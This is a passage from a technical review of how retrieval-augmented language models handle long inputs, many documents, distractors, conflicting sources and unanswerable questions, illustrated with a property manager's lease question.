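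Most of the other experiments can't show how common such errors are. Gao and colleagues and Lee and colleagues measured whether answers were right, so they scored a value copied from a distractor the same as an invented value or a refusal. Seekr did trace some errors to the wrong statement by estimating which source had shaped each answer.

When identical sentences have different codes, no choice of code has adequate support, and even a correct guess would be unfounded. Ghaffari and colleagues noticed that Gemma sometimes listed several candidate codes instead of choosing one. They counted only whether the true code appeared in the reply. But for a manager with several unlabelled notice clauses, a list of the possible periods would be more useful than any single number.

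## Longer input and more documents, taken separately

Pasting fifty more leases into the prompt adds documents, tokens and rival passages at once. It can also put clause 17 hundreds of thousands of tokens away from the question, and it gives the model more leases to compare if the manager asks which unit has the longest notice period. The filtering tests by Gao and colleagues suggested that length itself does some harm, but isolating its effect requires experiments that change one factor at a time.

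### Accuracy as a search returns more passages

In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) measured the usual case, where input length and the number of documents increase together. They gave four models more and more Wikipedia passages, each under 100 words, to answer questions from Natural Questions. They retrieved the passages with either BM25 or an embedding model called e5, which found more of the relevant ones (its recall in the first 40 results was 0.90, against 0.73 for BM25). As passages were added, accuracy with e5 rose at first and then levelled off or fell sharply, while accuracy with BM25 mostly kept rising or fell slightly.

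Accuracy rises at first because a longer list is more likely to include the gold passage. A good search ranks that passage near the top, so the passages further down are mostly distractors. Distractors from a good search also do more harm. Jin and colleagues combined one gold passage with varying numbers of distractors, chosen at random or by one of three search methods. Accuracy generally fell as they added distractors, and those from e5 did more harm than those from BM25 or random ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro coped well with random passages but not with hard distractors. All the passages were about the same length, so the gap between random and hard distractors, for a given number of them, reflects similarity. The decline as distractors are added could still come from the longer input, the larger number of distractors, or both.

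*Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found the same rise and fall in most of the models it covered. Accuracy stayed consistent beyond 64,000 tokens in only a handful of the newest models.

### Length with little or nothing to distract

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, lengthened the input without changing the problems or adding text that competed with the evidence. They split each problem into the evidence, which contains everything needed to solve it, and the question, and put filler between the two. The problems were sums of three numbers from a list of fifty, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (HumanEval).

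In a separate run, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to copy out the evidence and question exactly. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, it copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems without a mistake, the same number as without filler. Its accuracy in answering the same problems fell by 24.2%.

Essays might still distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, accuracy still fell by at least 7 points in both of the small open models they tested, and Llama lost 48 points on the sums. They then masked the filler so that the attention calculation skipped it. The only remaining difference from the short version was that the evidence and the question were further apart. The table gives accuracy without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

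| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | Llama-3.1-8B, masked filler | Mistral-7B, no filler | Mistral-7B, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

On HumanEval, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler but only 19 with visible spaces. Training is unlikely to have included an empty gap of 30,000 positions, so masking itself may lower the score.

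In another test, Du and colleagues put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence came right before the question. Accuracy still fell, by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. They conclude that input length itself lowers accuracy, regardless of distraction and of where the evidence is. This conclusion goes slightly further than the experiments show, because none of them removed distraction and distance together. The evidence was still far from the question when the filler was masked, and the 30,000 spaces could still draw attention when the evidence was moved. Putting masked filler before the evidence would have been a cleaner test. The term "perfect retrieval" is also generous, because a model that can copy the evidence when asked doesn't necessarily find it when solving the problem.

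The spaces lowered scores less for three commercial models of the time. At 30,000, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and none on the sums, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. The exception was Claude's score on MMLU, which fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among MMLU's four options would score about 25%, so Claude probably failed to give answers the scoring could recognize, rather than choosing wrong options.

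As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant evidence and then answer from a new prompt containing only the copy and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of the gain was unrelated to length, because the method also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without filler. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on questions with real distractor documents. For the lease of unit 12, the model would copy clause 17 and the heading of its lease, then answer from those few lines. If it copied the clause from unit 21's lease instead, the second step could not correct the mistake.

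Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Its main experiments kept the question and a planted sentence containing the answer the same while lengthening the surrounding text. Performance fell as the text got longer, and it fell faster when the planted sentence was less similar to the question. Chroma makes a search database for AI applications, so it benefits if developers select short passages instead of filling the context window. It published its code, so others can repeat the tests.

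In Chroma's tests, all 18 models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were in random order than when the text made sense. This is hard to explain by length, because the number of words was the same. Chroma offers no firm explanation.

### More documents in the same space

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, instead kept the length fixed and varied the number of documents. They used 2,417 questions that require combining facts, such as "What is the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics?" Each question comes with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, of which two to four contain the necessary facts. The researchers removed the distractor paragraphs in steps until only those two to four remained. At each step, they lengthened the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia pages, so the total length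 and the positions of the key facts stayed about the same.

Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 generally scored 5% to 10% higher with fewer documents, though the effect was weaker in their smaller versions. Qwen2 scored about the same regardless of the number of documents. Levy, Mazor and colleagues conclude that handling many documents is a separate difficulty from handling a long context.

In their own follow-up test, which used random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors, the larger models did better with more documents. If the number of documents were harmful in itself, random documents should have lowered the scores too. The original distractors were search results for the question, and the text that replaced them came from before or after a paragraph on its page, so removing documents probably removed hard distractors as well. In the follow-up test, adding documents replaced text from the relevant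 pages with text about something else. The similarity of the distractors explains both results without a separate effect from the number of documents.

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of similarity from that of length, using whole documents. The study took 270 questions, each answerable from one long document, and added two or four other documents, either hard distractors or random documents. The random documents were hard distractors from other questions, so both kinds had the same range of lengths, 10 to 40 pages. The table gives accuracy as graded by an LLM judge.

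| Added documents | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| 2 random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| 2 hard | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| 4 random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| 4 hard | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

Adding four random documents roughly tripled the median text length, from about 116,000 characters to 362,000, but lowered GPT-5 mini's score by only 1.5 points. Adding four hard documents lowered it by 5.6 points. Over both sizes, the difference between hard and random documents was statistically significant for GPT-5 mini (p = 0.016). Luo and colleagues conclude that the decline comes from similarity rather than length.

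The other models' results support this less well. Grok lost 3.7 points with four random documents and 6.2 with four hard ones, so more than half of its decline occurred even when the added documents weren't chosen for similarity. Gemini did slightly better with four hard documents than with four random ones. The differences are small (4 points is about eleven questions), and each figure comes from a single run. The texts with hard distractors were also 6% to 11% longer than those with random ones. The experiment does show fairly clearly that these models can take in several long, unrelated documents with little loss of accuracy.

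### Three explanations for the effect of length

Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind attributes the decline to diluted attention, according to The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results*. Even easy distractors take some attention from the gold passage. In the earlier illustration, the gold passage received 81% of the attention with 1,000 easy tokens per gold token. By the same formula, it would receive 67% with 2,000 and 29% with 10,000.

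Du and colleagues favour the explanation that models handle large distances between the evidence and the question poorly because they rarely train on such examples. This would also explain why the commercial models lost less, if they had more training on long texts.

The remaining explanation is that longer inputs often require the model to combine information in more steps. Finding the longest notice period among fifty-one leases takes more comparisons than finding it among two, and the model can get any of them wrong.

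The explanations make different predictions for the experiments with filler.

| Test | Diluted attention | Distances rare in training | More steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked filler between evidence and question | No fall | Fall | No fall | Fall of 8 to 50 points |
| Spaces before the evidence, which is next to the question | Fall | No fall | No fall | Fall of up to 20 points |

Neither dilution nor distance alone predicts both results, so both may contribute. Additional steps can't explain either result, because the problems stayed the same, but they matter when a longer input also makes the task harder.

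### How far the declines hold in 2026

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do much better on long inputs. One common test, MRCR, hides several similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. In early 2026, with eight requests in a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25.9%, according to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*.

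OpenAI has since published results for two of its later models:

| Length of the conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512,000 to a million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

For this kind of lookup, the decline has almost gone in GPT-6 Astra, even though the conversation contains rivals to the right reply.

Tasks with more steps still get harder as prompts grow. In GraphWalks, the prompt lists the links in a network, and the model follows them outward from a starting point. Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model, scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens but 79.4 at a million, according to Anthropic documentation cited by the blog Agentpedia. As Chroma points out, a longer prompt in this test also means a larger network to search, so the fall doesn't show the effect of length alone. On a simpler version, which asks only which points link directly to a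 given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. The prompts were equally long, so the extra steps probably account for most of the difference between 79.4 and 97.5.

Questions are also hard to answer when their wording doesn't match the answer's. In NoLiMa, a benchmark that avoids shared keywords, one question is which character has been to Helsinki, but the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Answering it requires knowing that the museum is in Helsinki. The Decoder reports that even 2025 reasoning models lost a lot of accuracy on NoLiMa as the context grew. The manager's question about a "notice period" would be similarly difficult if the lease said only that a tenant "may leave once two rent days have passed".

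The size of a model's context window is little guide to how well it handles longer input or more documents. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, accepts a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Mythos 5 also accepted a million tokens, but its accuracy at that length depended heavily on the task.

### Position within the context

Older models were also sensitive to where the answer appeared in the input. According to Luo and colleagues' summary, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy was highest when the relevant information was near the start or end of the input and lowest when it was in the middle. Jin and colleagues used this to improve RAG without further training. They put the best search results at the two ends of the list and the worst in the middle, so that five passages ranked 1 to 5 appear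 in the order 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. This made little difference with few passages but consistently helped with many.

The effect seems much weaker now. Chroma put its planted sentence in eleven positions and found no notable difference. When models had to copy a long run of repeated words, however, they placed the one odd word more accurately if it came early. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found only small differences by position for the open model gpt-oss-120b at 16,000 tokens, but this is only indirect evidence because it measured how safely the model responded, not whether it found a fact. GPT-6 Astra's 100% on MRCR is stronger evidence, since any weak spot in the middle would have lowered that score, though a harder task could still reveal one.

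### Lower accuracy and more hallucination

Nearly all of these results are about accuracy, which counts refusals and incomplete answers as failures along with hallucinations.

Some of the failures were clearly refusals. In an example from Du and colleagues, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model repeated these facts and then replied that it couldn't determine x3 because it didn't have the value of x2. Chroma found the same kind of failure in tests on long chat histories. It asked each of 306 questions twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they abstained more often with the full history. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the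 planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates weren't in the history, although they were.

In Chroma's tests with distractors, Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates and GPT models the highest, often with confident wrong answers. A model can therefore lose more accuracy than another as the context grows and still hallucinate less. If a model incorrectly tells the property manager that the lease has no notice period, somebody has to look it up, but if it incorrectly says "thirty days", somebody may send an invalid notice.

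The other experiments make this harder to see. Luo and colleagues told the models to reply "Not answerable" if the documents didn't contain the answer, but counted every such reply as wrong, so the extra errors with hard distractors could in principle all be refusals. Levy, Mazor and colleagues scored answers by word overlap, which also penalizes incomplete answers. Jin and colleagues print one error that would count as a hallucination under a broad definition. When asked which film features the Fidelity Fiduciary Bank, Gemma-2-9B named a song about the bank, although the first passage identified the song as one from *Mary Poppins*.

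## Four kinds of diversity in a corpus

The company's archive becomes more varied when it gains invoices, takes over leases written by another law firm, or keeps old leases beside new ones, and when a clerk files a summary sheet that contradicts a lease. Each change affects the answer to the question about unit 12 differently.

| Kind of diversity | What varies | Example in the archive | Effect on the question about unit 12 |
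|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | What the documents are about | Invoices and minutes beside leases | Few new passages about notice periods |
| Form | Wording and layout | Leases from several law firms, not one template | Clauses are easier to tell apart but may match the question less well |
| Version | The period a document applies to | The 2019 and 2024 leases | Several notice periods, each correct for its own time |
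| Testimony | What documents assert about the same thing | Clause 17 says sixty days, and a summary sheet for the same lease says forty-five | Incompatible answers to one question |

A program can have trouble telling these kinds of diversity apart. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) describes a method that merges "New York City" and "NYC" into one answer, so that both wordings count as evidence for it, but treats two different dates as competing answers. Differences in version can also be hard to separate from differences in testimony. In an example from *Narrative Consolidation* (2025), successive reports of a plane crash give different casualty counts as the facts change. Other contradictions arise because a report is wrong, and political news sources may describe the same event from opposing viewpoints.

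### Topic and form

Documents on unrelated topics add few strong rivals to the correct passage, as with the invoices in the crowding calculation. The most direct evidence is the patent experiment by Venugopal and colleagues, which compared two corpora of nearly equal size and found the more varied one easier to search. The mixed corpus that Levy and colleagues used is weaker evidence on variety, because they enlarged it with documents from the same sources.

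Documents on a new topic can still contain rival passages. A lift maintenance contract is about machinery, but it also has a notice clause, which could compete with clause 17 if it names the building.

Claude Sonnet 4's errors among the identically worded records in Ghaffari and colleagues' study suggest that documents with the same form can do more harm than documents with varied forms. Leases from several law firms, for example, would give the model more cues to tell them apart than leases written from one template. But their wording would also vary more, which could make it harder to match the right clause with the question.

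The evidence on form is thin. A proper test would involve writing the same set of leases once from a single template and once in many styles, then comparing the errors. None of the experiments described so far does this.

### Questions with more than one supported answer

If the manager asks for the notice period of unit 12 without giving a year, one lease supports an answer of ninety days and another supports sixty. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into Conflicts* that different causes of disagreement call for different answers. They collected 458 questions from datasets likely to produce disagreement and retrieved an average of 9.2 web pages for each. Two annotators independently labelled how the pages were related, and a third reviewed the result.

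The table gives the kind of answer the researchers expected in each case and how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, gave it. The fifth column shows results when the model first identified the type of conflict, and the last column shows results when the researchers told it the type.

| Relation among the pages | Expected answer | Questions | Plain prompt | Model identifies type | Model told type |
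|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | One direct answer | 161 | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Compatible partial answers | Combine them without presenting a debate | 115 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Summarize the debate neutrally | 115 | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated or false information | Prefer the current or accurate source | 67 | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

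The model did worst with conflicting opinions, where it often presented only one view or strongly favoured one. It sometimes hedged even when nothing was in dispute. Only five questions involved false information. The counts don't show how common each type of conflict is on the web, because they depend on how the researchers chose the questions.

Across six model settings with a plain prompt, the pages supported 90.5% to 98.5% of the factual sentences, but only 59.4% to 68.3% of the answers handled the disagreement as expected. A language model graded the answers, and its judgments of how they handled disagreement matched human judgments for 89 of 100 answers. An answer can get an almost perfect score for faithfulness without showing that its sources disagree.

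Some apparent conflicts come from splitting documents into short extracts. When Cattan and colleagues searched for when Toyota "first came", the extracts gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history. In the same way, notice clauses could seem to conflict if they were cut off from their headings.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), Wang, Prasad and colleagues combined several causes of disagreement in one test. One question is when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and a professor of the same name in 1956, and a false document gives 1998. Each of the 500 questions has one to three valid answers, and each valid answer has one to three supporting documents. The researchers added up to two documents with a false answer and up to two irrelevant ones. The model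 received an average of 5.53 documents per question.

A response counted as correct only if it gave every valid answer and no false one. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama-3.3-70B succeeded on 32.6% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini on 25.0% and Qwen2.5-72B on 20.6%. These scores are low for such short inputs, partly because a response with two of three valid answers counted as a failure.

Wang and colleagues also varied the balance of evidence for Llama. When one valid answer had a single supporting document and the other had up to three, the score fell by as much as 8%, apparently because the model favoured the answer with more documents. When they instead added up to three documents supporting a false answer, the score fell by 46%. An office archive can easily become unbalanced. If clerks copied an old notice period into three emails, the emails would outnumber the lease that changed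 it, although they aren't independent evidence.

Their remedy gives each document to a separate copy of the model, has the copies debate, and combines their answers. It raised the scores only to between 26.4% and 34.4%. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapts the idea to conflicts between Chinese and English documents. It did better than a single prompt on documents written to a regular pattern, but worse on more natural versions of the text. A program with fixed rules got every answer right on the regular documents. Uniform documents can therefore make extraction easy for a simple program even where they might confuse a language model.

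### A document against model memory

A supplied document can also conflict with what the model learned in training. Earlier studies seemed to disagree about which one models follow. In one study, models kept their memorized answer about 47% of the time, and in another they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to differences in the documents. The first study swapped a name and left the rest of the passage unchanged, which made it incoherent, while the second used fluent text written to support the false answer.

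Jeripity Venkata tested five recent models on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. When a single sentence before the question gave a wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had given their own answer earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Well-known facts were harder to overturn in this second setup, where Llama 4 Maverick accepted the wrong answer for 84.6% of the obscure subjects and 53.8% of the popular ones.

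Instructions mattered even more. The models nearly always followed the document when told to answer from it alone, but they still followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise found that the same conflicting text can help or harm, depending on whether the task calls for the document or for memory.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 mostly small open models with prompts that state a false capital and then ask for the capital. Rewording the question alone could change how often a model answered from memory by at least 80 percentage points. Unrelated text between the false statement and the question could also change whether a model answered from memory or from the prompt, even though the text contained no rival answer. After about 128 tokens on plant cells, one Pythia model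 gave the false capital 93% of the time, up from 29%. In some other models, the same kind of text had the opposite effect.

For the lease of unit 12, a model might give a common notice period instead of relying on clause 17 if the clause looked odd. Testing for this would require changing the clause and seeing whether the answer changed.

### RAGStress

The largest of these experiments, by Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, corrupted the documents in a corpus in controlled ways. They started with 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects and turned each into a short reference article that states the question, the options and the correct answer. A language model, Claude 3 Haiku, then wrote twelve corrupted versions of each article, covering four kinds of corruption at three levels of severity:

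- Factual corruption replaces the correct answer with a wrong option. Severity sets how plausible the wrong option is.
- A numeric typo drops, adds or swaps digits in the correct answer but leaves its letter unchanged. Severity sets the size of the error.
- Relevance poisoning adds two or three off-topic sentences. Severity sets how far they stray from the subject.
- Contradiction injection adds a statement that another option is correct. Severity sets how assertive it is.

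The resulting corpus had 182,546 documents. For each test, a filter limited the search to one kind of document, and the model received the top five results. Five models answered the same 700 questions under every condition, including with no documents, with only clean documents, and with a search of the whole corpus. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Figures for the first three kinds of corruption are averages over the three severities.

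| Documents supplied | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Numeric typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction, subtle | 55.7 | 89.1 | 67.1 | 44.9 | 38.0 |
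| Contradiction, moderate | 41.1 | 88.4 | 59.7 | 35.7 | 23.1 |
| Contradiction, obvious | 56.1 | 90.1 | 68.1 | 45.6 | 33.9 |
| Whole corpus | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

Off-topic sentences did almost no harm, which fits the argument that unrelated topics add few rivals. According to the paper's main text, this corruption replaces useful content with filler, but according to its appendix, the correct answer stays in the article. The results favour the appendix's description. Llama scored 94.0% with these articles and 42.3% with no documents, a gap that would be very unlikely if the articles lacked the answer.

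Every model did worse with factually corrupted documents than with no documents. Scoring higher without documents didn't reliably protect a model from this. Qwen3-32B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 without documents, but 45 points lower than Claude with the corrupted ones.

However, these scores measure factuality, not faithfulness. When the article names the wrong option, a model that follows it faithfully gets the question wrong. Opus did well because it often overrode the article, which it could do only by knowing or working out the answer. If a lease gave the wrong notice period, Opus could neither know nor work out the right one.

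Severity made little difference except for contradictions. Moderate contradictions did the most harm to all five models, though the difference for Opus was negligible. Claude 3 Haiku set the severity levels and no person checked them, so this result may only reflect how it wrote the moderate versions.

The contradictions are also within a single article rather than between two documents, like a lease whose schedule disagrees with clause 17. The models had to answer with one letter, so they couldn't report the conflict. This format probably understates the harm from typos too, because a model can still pick the right letter when the number in the text is wrong, whereas a lease that said "600 days" by mistake would lead directly to a wrong answer.

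Searching the whole corpus comes closest to testing disagreement between documents. Opus answered 95.0% of questions correctly, even though about 79% of the retrieved documents were corrupted. This is less impressive than it sounds because most versions of each article still support the right answer. Of the thirteen versions, seven name only the correct option, three name only a wrong one and three name both.

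### Whether more training strengthens memory

A model trained on a larger corpus learns more facts, and might therefore override the documents it receives more often. Several results suggest this. *Context-DPO* (2024) found that larger and newer models tended to be less faithful to the supplied text. *When Less is More* (2026) reports that when models compress a text, larger ones more often replace its facts with what they learned in training. Among the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, larger ones also chose the memorized answer more often (a rank correlation of 0.53).

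Part of that correlation arises because some small models couldn't name the author of a single book in the test, so they could only follow the prompt. The correlation with size was weaker for capitals and official languages, which even fairly small models had memorized.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger models gave up memorized answers more readily than smaller ones. The recent models that Jeripity Venkata tested mostly accepted a single contradicting sentence. Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training, which follows the initial training on text, lowered reliance on memory by 12.7 points on average in the Qwen3 models but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3.

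In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that the largest models they tested were four times as resistant to false statements in the context as the smallest, but twice as likely to copy arbitrary tokens from it.

Most of these comparisons vary the number of parameters, not the amount of training text. All the Pythia models, for example, trained on 300 billion tokens. The Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion, and in the two largest, the frequency of a country's name no longer predicted whether the model would answer from memory instead of the document. A model trained on that much text may firmly memorize even rare facts. But Fouilhé and colleagues estimated the frequencies from other text, which may not match what Qwen3 trained on. A clean test would train the same model on different amounts of text and give each version the same conflicting documents.

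### Combining documents in a summary

Summaries raise a further problem because a single sentence may draw on several documents. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models to summarize what 2 to 10 news articles or conversations said about a given subtopic. On average, up to 45% of the points in the news summaries and 75% of those in the conversation summaries counted as hallucinated. Going from 2 documents to 10 changed the rate by no more than about 5 percentage points for most models, though it rose by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. However, the summaries left out more of the relevant information as documents were added.

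These high rates depend on a broad definition of hallucination, which included any point that matched none of the subtopic's reference points, even if the documents supported it. Among more than 700 points examined from summaries of two documents, most of the errors were vague, redundant or off-topic statements. In the news summaries, fabrications made up no more than 9% of any model's errors. The documents were artificial and contained no contradictions, so the experiment provides little evidence about diversity of testimony.

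Belem and colleagues also asked for only the points that several documents shared, and the hallucination rate rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. In the news summaries they examined, well over half of all errors were points that came from only one document. For example, if one tenant complains about the heating and the summary says "tenants complained about the heating", it wrongly presents one person's complaint as shared.

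Documents that disagree can lead to the opposite error, leaving one side out. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, tested this on 245 news stories with known conflicts between sources, such as different death tolls. A language model that wrote each summary in one step reported both sides of only 18% of the conflicts and typically gave a single consensus figure. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls this error source blending, in which a system merges conflicting sources into one conclusion without mentioning the conflict.

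Guan's own method splits every document into claims, each tied to an exact quotation. It then groups claims that say the same thing, marks those that contradict each other, and writes the summary from the groups. It reported 61% of the conflicts and attributed each side to the correct source 73% of the time, but used about eight times as much computation as a one-step summary.

A claim can also join facts from two documents. For example, if clause 17 of a lease requires sixty days' notice and an email shows that the tenant gave notice on 1 March, the lease ends on 30 April. Neither document supports that date alone, so a check of one document at a time would reject it. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) uses a separate label for claims that two documents support only together.

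A model can make an error by joining facts that are each accurate. For example, it might take the right to end the lease early from the 2019 lease and the sixty days from the 2024 lease, and write that "the tenant may leave after the first year on sixty days' notice." Every part of that sentence has a source, but the terms may never have applied together. An archive with more versions allows more such combinations, though these experiments don't measure how often models make them.

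### Answering from sources that disagree

Suppose the search returns clause 17, which specifies sixty days, and the clerk's sheet for the same lease, which lists forty-five. The answer "sixty days" is correct, and a supplied document supports it, but it doesn't reflect the documents as a whole because it omits their disagreement. The model might answer "forty-five days" another time. The manager can't tell whether the model had a basis for using the lease or selected it by chance, and nobody learns that the sheet needs correcting.

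One objection is that an answer shouldn't list every bad document in the archive. Under Cattan and colleagues' guidelines, a model should disregard inaccurate sources and may mention outdated ones. That is sensible when the model can establish which source is wrong. Here it can, because the sheet only summarizes the lease, but the answer should still include that reason, since it justifies the choice. It can do so briefly enough for a busy manager: "Sixty days under clause 17 of the signed lease, although a summary sheet says forty-five."

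The 2019 lease needs no such mention when the question specifies 2024, because it answers a different question. If the question gives no year, the answer should give both notice periods with their dates, or say which lease is in force. If the landlord's email says the parties agreed to shorten the notice period and the tenant's email denies it, a good answer reports both accounts and doesn't choose between them unless another document resolves the disagreement.

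Ordinary checks don't encourage such answers. Many count a claim as supported if any document supports it, so both "sixty days" and "forty-five days" would pass. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, instead compare each claim with every document separately. If $D^+$ is the set of documents that support a claim and $D^-$ the set that contradict it, the claim's conflict ratio is

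$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+|+|D^-|}$$

When the lease and the sheet are the only documents, "sixty days" has a ratio of one half. The longer answer above has a ratio of zero if the checker treats it as one claim, because each document supports part of it and neither contradicts the whole.

Liu and colleagues had three recent models write 100 reports each from documents that disagreed. With a plain prompt, 51% to 54% of the claims were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Asking the models to acknowledge disagreement lowered this share by less than two percentage points, and more detailed instructions raised it slightly for one model. The measure may unfairly penalize careful writing, since a checker that splits "one document says sixty, another says forty-five" into two claims can find a conflict in each.

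Showing a model the specific conflicts worked better. It raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 84.9% to 89.0% on a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The method can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. One model first answered correctly that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several retrieved pages said chewing it was illegal.

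## Answers invented when the documents hold none

If no document gives a notice period for unit 12, the right reply to the manager is to say so, and an answer of "three months" is a fabrication.

### Inventing a fact and missing one

Fabrication is a different failure from overlooking or misreading a fact that is there.

| Supplied documents | Model gives a notice period | Model says the documents give none |
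|---|---|---|
| Include clause 17 | Correct if it says sixty days, otherwise a misreading or an answer from the wrong lease | Missed fact |
| Include no notice clause for unit 12 | Fabrication | Correct abstention |

A model should abstain when the text it received doesn't contain the answer, even if the archive does. If a question depends on clause 17, for example, the model should abstain whether the search missed the clause or the clause doesn't exist.

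A fabrication rate is the share of unanswerable questions that get a specific answer, so it can be much higher than the share of all questions that get an invented one. At a fabrication rate of 25%, a manager who asks a hundred questions, four of them unanswerable, should expect one invented answer. Someone who often asks about optional clauses, which a document may lack, will see far more.

### Why guessing pays

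Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because most tests reward it. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average. Abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever $p$ is above zero.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a guess earns on average

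$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is positive only if $p > L/(1+L)$. Conversely, a tester who wants models to answer only when they are more than $t$ confident should set the penalty at $L = t/(1-t)$. The last column of the table applies this to a model that hasn't received clause 17 but has a 40% chance of guessing sixty days correctly.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Average score of a guess with a 40% chance |
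|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.40 |
| 1 | Above 50% | −0.20 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −1.40 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −5.00 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. They point out that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a model still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing useful. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of abstention, includes questions whose answers come only from web pages published after the training data of GPT-OSS 120B ends. Without any documents, that model still scored 19.8% on these questions by guessing, where abstaining would have scored zero.

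The argument assumes that abstaining never earns credit. If a test includes unanswerable questions and marks "the documents don't say" as correct for those, guessing can score lower than abstaining even when wrong answers carry no penalty. Let $q$ be the probability that the documents hold an answer the model has failed to find. A guess then earns $qp$ on average and abstaining earns $1-q$. With $p$ at 40%, abstaining scores higher unless $q$ is above about 71%.

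Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how scoring affects the appeal of a simple safeguard, in which the model answers a factual question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. They asked 4,326 questions and supplied no documents. The table gives results without and with the safeguard. The share of wrong answers is calculated from their published scores.

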